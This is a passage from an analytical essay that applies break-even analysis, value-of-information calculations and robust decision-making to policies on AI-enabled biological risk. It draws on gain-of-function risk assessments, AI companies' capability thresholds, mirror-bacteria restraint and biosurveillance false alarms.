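A third kind of model adds a sequence of moves. The defender invests, the attacker sees some of the investment and chooses what to do, and the defender then responds to the attack. The analyst solves the model backwards, starting with the defender's best response to each possible attack. This suits decisions about vaccines or spare equipment, whose value depends on what happens after an attack begins. However, the analyst must estimate the costs and effects of every option at every stage, so the model can easily end up with more unknown numbers than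 the product of estimates it was meant to replace.

The list of options is the hardest part to get right for a technology that nobody has built. An analyst can include the attacks and defences that people have already thought of, but missing one option can matter more than how precisely all the others are estimated, as in the example of the forgotten laboratory.

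## Which decisions can such estimates support?

An estimate can support a decision if no plausible error in the estimate would change that decision. Righetti estimates that AI could add about $100 billion a year in harm through lone attackers, with a range from $10 billion to $1 trillion. Some policy decisions would be the same anywhere in that hundredfold range, but other policies could be anything from an excellent investment to a huge waste, depending on the true figure.

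### A cheap safeguard and an expensive delay

Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million a year and would halve the added harm. At $100 billion, it saves $50 billion. In a break-even analysis, the analyst works out how low the harm could be before the safeguard stopped being worth its price:

break-even harm = yearly cost of the policy ÷ share of the harm it prevents

If a technology's estimated harm is $100 billion a year, a safeguard that halves the harm and costs $200 million a year would break even at a true harm of $400 million, so it would be worth its cost even if the estimate were 250 times too high. If delaying an AI system would also halve the harm but cost $50 billion a year in lost benefits, the delay would break even at a true harm of $100 billion, the same as the estimate. The delay would lose $45 billion a year if the true harm were $10 billion and gain $450 billion a year if it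 were $1 trillion.

Some of the earlier doubts about Righetti's model are large enough to change these conclusions. If his rates of intent are thirty times too high, the added harm is about $3 billion, and the safeguard still saves eight times what it costs. If newly capable people are only a tenth as likely to attack as those who are already capable, the added harm falls about 17-fold, and the safeguard still saves more than it costs. If both are true, the harm falls about 500-fold and the safeguard costs more than it saves. The delay is no longer worthwhile if even one of them is true.

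Righetti's $100 billion figure comes from medians, and the delay looks better if the government uses the mean instead. If his range is a 90% interval from a log-normal distribution, the mean is about $270 billion, and the delay saves about $133 billion on average at a cost of $50 billion. But if the whole range is three times too high, the delay no longer saves more than it costs.

The share of harm prevented is also an estimate. If the harm is $100 billion, the safeguard needs to prevent 0.2% of it to pay for itself, and if the harm is $10 billion, it needs to prevent 2%. A delay might prevent nothing, because it only postpones the harm unless somebody uses the time to build defences.

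Break-even analysis can also replace an estimate that nobody can make. Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, used it when assessing research on modified influenza viruses and coronaviruses for the US government (Casagrande 2016, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*). The firm calculated how often a deliberate act such as theft would have to infect a member of the public to match the risk from accidents, instead of predicting how often such acts would happen. The answer was once every 50 to 200 years. Past incidents seemed frequent enough for Casagrande to recommend giving security as much attention as safety. The comparison was weak because Gryphon did not know the accident rate well either.

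### When another trial is worth its cost

The value of information is the average gain from deciding after seeing a result instead of before. Suppose the added harm is equally likely to be $20 billion or $180 billion a year, for an average of $100 billion. The delay costs $50 billion and halves the harm, so a government that had to decide today would expect no net gain from imposing it. If the government could learn the true figure first, it would delay only in the worse case, where the delay saves $90 billion for a net gain of $40 billion. That case has a 50% chance, so perfect information is worth $20 billion a year.

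Real trials are less reliable. If a trial pointed to the correct figure 80% of the time, delay after a bad result would save $74 billion on average, a net gain of $24 billion. Half of all trials would give a bad result, so the trial would be worth $12 billion a year. Even a trial that was right 55% of the time would be worth $2 billion, while a trial with 640 novices might cost $8 million.

The same trial is worth nothing for the decision on the $200 million safeguard, because the government should buy the safeguard whichever figure is true. If the trial and its analysis took eight months, waiting for the result would cost the government about $33 billion in lost savings under the central estimate.

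No trial measures total harm, so organisers have to choose which factor to study. Righetti judges the evidence weakest on how many people would try to attack and whether a released virus would spread, and strongest on how many people have the means and how severe epidemics are. Yet his range for deaths per epidemic is hundredfold, while his range for the chance that a released virus starts an epidemic is only fourfold (10% to 40%). If these ranges are right, there is more to gain from narrowing the estimate of severity than the estimate of spread, but the fourfold range is too narrow if he is right about the evidence.

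Some information is also dangerous to collect. Testing whether a modified virus could cause an epidemic may require making the virus. The experiment has to be worth the risk it creates as well as the money it costs.

### Policies that hold up across many estimates

Robust decision-making, a method developed largely at RAND, is meant for cases where analysts cannot agree on one set of probabilities. Analysts test each policy under many combinations of assumptions, note where it does badly, and look for a policy that does tolerably well under most of those combinations. The table shows a small example. Each cell gives the policy's yearly cost plus the remaining harm, in billions of dollars, assuming that the safeguard and the delay each halve whatever harm the other leaves.

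| Policy | Harm would be $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Safeguard | 0.7 | 5.2 | 50 | 500 |
| Delay | 50.5 | 55 | 100 | 550 |
| Both | 50.5 | 53 | 75 | 300 |

The safeguard alone is the cheapest policy in the first three columns, but in the last it costs $200 billion more than doing both. Doing both is never more than about $50 billion worse than the best choice. A government that wanted to limit its largest possible mistake would choose both, while one that found the $1 trillion in the last column far-fetched would buy only the safeguard. The method shows that the two governments disagree only about that column, but it does not settle the disagreement.

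Once the safeguard is in place, only half of the harm is left for the delay to reduce, so the delay's break-even point rises from $100 billion to $200 billion. The government could adopt the safeguard now and prepare a delay that it would impose only if later evidence indicated a value above $200 billion. This works if the evidence arrives in time and the government is willing to act on it.

Defences that help against several threats also tend to do well in this kind of test. At the roundtable behind the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), some participants called monitoring and emergency response "no-regret" measures because they reduce harm across many scenarios. Better disease surveillance, for example, would help in a natural epidemic even if no terrorist ever attacked. The term overstates the case, since money spent on monitoring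 can't be spent on hospitals, but the value of these measures depends less on the estimate of attacks than the value of other measures does.

### The gain-of-function assessment

Relative estimates, such as which of two safeguards helps more, are usually safer than absolute ones because many errors affect both sides of the comparison equally. Gryphon's assessment is a good example, partly because the firm was asked for an absolute figure and could not produce one.

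Gain-of-function research changes an organism so that it acquires or strengthens some ability. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious. According to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, the firm Gryphon then received a $1.1 million contract to analyse the risks and benefits. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, write that missing data "forced" the firm to report relative risk. Human error was the main cause of accidents in their analysis, but they found only one source that had measured it in biological laboratories, so they had to borrow most of their error rates from other industries, chiefly aerospace and nuclear power.

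Gryphon calculated the risk from accidents as

risk = chance that someone becomes infected × chance that the outbreak escapes local control × harm if it does

If the same people handle an ordinary strain and a modified one in the same laboratory, the accident rate is about equal for both and drops out of the ratio of their risks. For one kind of modified seasonal influenza, Casagrande multiplied a two- to threefold rise in the chance of escape by a tenfold rise in deaths and got a 20- to 30-fold increase in risk. That ratio would be the same even if the assumed accident rate were a thousand times too high.

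Errors cancel only when both estimates share them. If staff handled the modified strain with better protective equipment, the infection rates would differ and the analyst would have to estimate the difference. Gryphon estimated such differences within fairly narrow ranges. It estimated that work with pandemic influenza in a more secure laboratory was 0.07 to 0.15 times as likely to cause an infection as work with seasonal influenza in an ordinary one.

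Absolute figures were far less certain. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, used the firm's draft to calculate the expected deaths from research on a type of bird flu modified to spread between mammals. Gryphon knew of no infections in about 100 laboratories over 20 years but assumed, for illustration, that three had gone unreported. That gives a rate of 0.15% per laboratory per year, which is also the upper limit that the 3/n rule gives for zero infections. Klotz used 3% of that rate for more secure laboratories, took Gryphon's 0.4% chance that an infection would lead to a pandemic, and assumed that a pandemic would kill 90 million people. The result was about 16 expected deaths per laboratory per year.

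Klotz thought the 0.4% might be 50 times too low, which would raise the estimate to 820 expected deaths a year. He also assumed that the virus would kill 5% of the people it infected, although some scientists put the rate for the natural virus at a small fraction of 1% and the World Health Organization put it at 60%. Expected deaths would be 0.3 a year with a fatality rate of 0.1% and Gryphon's chance of a pandemic, but nearly 10,000 a year with a rate of 60% and Klotz's higher chance. Any reasonable funding decision would differ between the two ends of that range.

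The relative figures were good enough to justify extra precautions for the modified strains, but, as Casagrande acknowledged, they could not show whether the research was worth doing. A hundredfold increase in a tiny risk may still leave a tiny risk, and another team might be working on a more dangerous natural virus. The choice of comparison also mattered. In January 2016 Gryphon's summary used the 1918 influenza virus as its benchmark. By February it had allowed for people's protection against that virus from a related strain that spread in 2009, which made the 1957 virus the riskiest natural pandemic strain. The 1957 virus would infect more than 100 times as many people as the 1918 virus and be a tenth as deadly, so it would kill more than ten times as many. A strain twice as dangerous as the 1918 virus would therefore be less than a fifth as dangerous as the 1957 virus.

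The government's advisers relied mostly on judgement. In May 2016, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) considered a working group's draft of *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research*. The draft proposed extra review for research that could produce a pathogen likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. Reviewers would weigh each project's risks and benefits against a set of principles, and could refuse some projects altogether. The draft set no maximum acceptable number of deaths. Ritterson and Casagrande thought the lack of absolute figures had left people arguing about what baseline risk was acceptable, which distracted them from the policy questions.

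Ritterson and Casagrande proposed spending $5 million a year to fill the gaps in the data. Righetti's figures imply roughly $8 million per death, so the spending would pay for itself if it prevented 0.6 expected deaths a year. On Klotz's lower estimate, ten laboratories would cause about 164 expected deaths a year, so reducing that number by 0.4% would be enough. If his estimate is 100 times too high, the reduction would have to be about 37%. Aviation accident rates fell by about two-thirds after regulators began collecting reports of minor incidents, which is some encouragement, though better aircraft and training must have helped too.

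### Thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

AI companies mostly avoid absolute risk estimates by using capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise to add safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that this is the most common approach in the companies' frameworks. It noted that risk models covering every scenario are extremely difficult to build, and recommended starting with a few scenarios. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gave a practical reason for using capability thresholds, which is that a model's abilities are easier to test than its risk is to estimate.

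Companies have also added safeguards without showing that a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Two months later OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies considered test scores but relied on judgement, and neither published a probability of attack to justify its decision.

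"Cannot rule it out" is a sensible standard for adopting a safeguard with few downsides, but not for imposing a delay with serious downsides, because small trials can rule out very little. Even if nobody succeeded in a trial, it would take about 300 participants to show with reasonable confidence that the success rate was below 1%. As models improve, all of them may meet the standard, and companies could then no longer use it to decide which ones need the strictest protection.

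The European Commission published the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign it agree to model how serious harm could come about and to estimate its probability and severity. They may express the estimate as a number, a range or a label such as "moderate". They also agree to define tiers of risk by what a model can do, and may add risk estimates to those definitions. A company can therefore comply without quantifying the harm it expects.

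Murray and colleagues want regulators to move towards thresholds based on expected harm. They point out that a rule of the form "if the model can do this, add that safeguard" does not show whether the safeguard is enough, since a company that cut the risk by 10% and one that cut it by 95% could both claim to have followed it. Testing abilities one at a time can also miss what an attacker could do by combining them. These are good reasons to estimate harm, but Murray and colleagues' nine cyber models are not yet precise enough to set a legal limit.

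*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests a compromise, that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. Suppose a company will accept $10 billion a year of added harm, and that harm rises in proportion to uplift. On Righetti's central estimate, enabling another 10% of science graduates to make a virus adds $100 billion, so the limit would be one percentage point. Across his range of estimates for the harm, the limit could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percentage points. To reliably detect a rise from 1% to 2%, a trial would need about 2,300 people in each group, some thirty times as many as Active Site had. In practice the company would have to use cheaper tests of capability instead, even for a threshold based on harm.

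OpenAI's framework comes closer to a limit on harm. Righetti quotes its definition of "severe harm" as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. He concludes that his scenario meets this definition. Its 12,000 added deaths a year do, but $100 billion on its own falls short of "hundreds of billions". The definition also gives no probability. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would be severe whether its chance of happening was 1% or one in a billion, so the company still has to judge what probability is too high.

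### Mirror life

Adamala and colleagues warned about mirror bacteria in 2024 and recommended restraint without estimating the probability of a disaster. They said that nobody should create the bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and asked funders not to support attempts to make them. They did not ask for a halt to research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful in medicine.

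A break-even calculation can help decide whether to restrain a technology without an estimate of the probability of disaster. Suppose the restraint costs $100 million a year in lost benefits, and a disaster would kill a billion people. If preventing a death is valued at $8 million, the restraint breaks even when it lowers the yearly chance of disaster by about one in 80 million. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, but someone who thinks the danger is at all plausible may be willing to say that the probability is higher than that.

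The case against mirror bacteria is stronger than this arithmetic alone, which would support a ban on almost any research for which somebody could imagine a billion deaths. Adamala and colleagues explain how the harm would happen and which steps other scientists could check. Restraint now would also not take away any existing product or treatment, because the bacteria are probably at least a decade away. Funders can change their minds if new evidence is reassuring, but it may be impossible to remove a mirror bacterium that has spread through the environment.

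### The dispute over using the numbers

Some researchers think the evidence on AI and biological attacks is too thin to guide policy. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the published studies and found many of them speculative or poorly documented. None of the studies comparing a language model with the internet had shown a clear, statistically significant increase in risk. Three of the four exercises in the paper's table involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific. The paper recommended analysing the whole chain from an attacker's intention to the release of a pathogen, and giving more attention to AI tools built specifically for biology.

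Peppin and colleagues were right that the evidence was thin, but that also weakens any reassurance from those studies. They themselves said it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility that AI increases biological risk, and described it as a future risk instead of an immediate one. They also agree with Murray and colleagues that a model's score on a biology test is a poor measure of real harm. Righetti's model is an attempt at the kind of whole-chain analysis they asked for.

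Carl Sagan's rule is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. For a policy decision, how much evidence is needed should also depend on the cost of acting. A government should want much better evidence before imposing a delay that costs $50 billion than before buying a $200 million safeguard, even if the same claim about AI is the reason for both.

In their 2024 essay *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters have neither a suitable reference class for human extinction by AI nor a theory from which to calculate its probability. They also argue that no one can check whether a forecaster is good at predicting such rare events. In their view, the probabilities are therefore subjective guesses, and governments that treat them as measurements could adopt drastic policies on very weak grounds.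 Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

This criticism applies less to Righetti's model than to forecasts of extinction, because some of the model's factors rest on real data, though others still depend largely on judgement. Better disease surveillance would satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor's rule. The $200 million safeguard might not, because the money would be wasted if the added harm were zero. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore agree with Righetti that the estimate is poor and still disagree about whether to buy the safeguard.

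A government that decides without an explicit estimate still implies one. If it expects the safeguard to halve the harm but rejects it because of the cost, it is acting as though the harm were below $400 million a year. Writing that figure down lets other people challenge it. However, someone may quote the $100 billion estimate without its range to justify the delay, which the estimate cannot support. Righetti argues for targeted safeguards, which he compares to requiring seatbelts instead of banning cars, and says that the risk calls for action "but not overreaction".

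Others would act on the possibility of catastrophe alone. Klotz calculated 16 expected deaths, but he called for a ban on the grounds that nobody knew how deadly the modified bird flu would be and that it could be very deadly. *A Plea for Caution*, written in 2012 about the same kind of research, said the risk of a human pandemic was unknown but real. It asked governments to limit the work to a few laboratories with the highest level of security and to require each project to show a considerable benefit.

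This position is strongest when the harm would be irreversible and the lost benefits small, and weaker when stopping could also lead to a catastrophe. Casagrande judged that several kinds of gain-of-function research have critical benefits, including for developing treatments. If a ban delayed a drug needed in a natural pandemic, many people could die as a result. Judging which danger is greater requires estimating the probability of both.

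### False alarms and missed warnings

Acting too late on a cheap safeguard costs far more than acting too early. On Righetti's central estimate, each year without the $200 million safeguard costs about $50 billion. At the bottom of his range, a year's delay still costs as much as paying for 24 years for a safeguard that proves unnecessary. The experts' forecasts for the virology test show how easily a government could act too late.

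Frequent false alarms can also leave people less safe. If officials learn to ignore a warning system, it provides little protection for its cost. BioWatch, a US system for detecting biological attacks on cities, repeatedly raised the alarm over harmless, naturally occurring microbes. The Federation of American Scientists reports that this undermined trust in the system and made a rapid response harder.

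Suppose 30 cities test their air every day, and one test in 10,000 gives a false alarm. There would be about one false alarm a year. If a real attack happened once a century and the system always detected it, only about one alarm in 110 would be real. The threshold for responding is

break-even probability = cost of responding ÷ harm that the response would prevent

If a full emergency response costs $500 million and would prevent $20 billion of harm, it is worthwhile only when the alarm has at least a 2.5% chance of being real. For these alarms, the chance is less than 1%. A second test that ruled out nine in ten false alarms would raise it to about 8%, enough to justify a full response. While waiting for that test, officials could telephone hospitals. If the calls cost $10,000 and would prevent $100 million of harm in a real attack, they would be worth making after every alarm.
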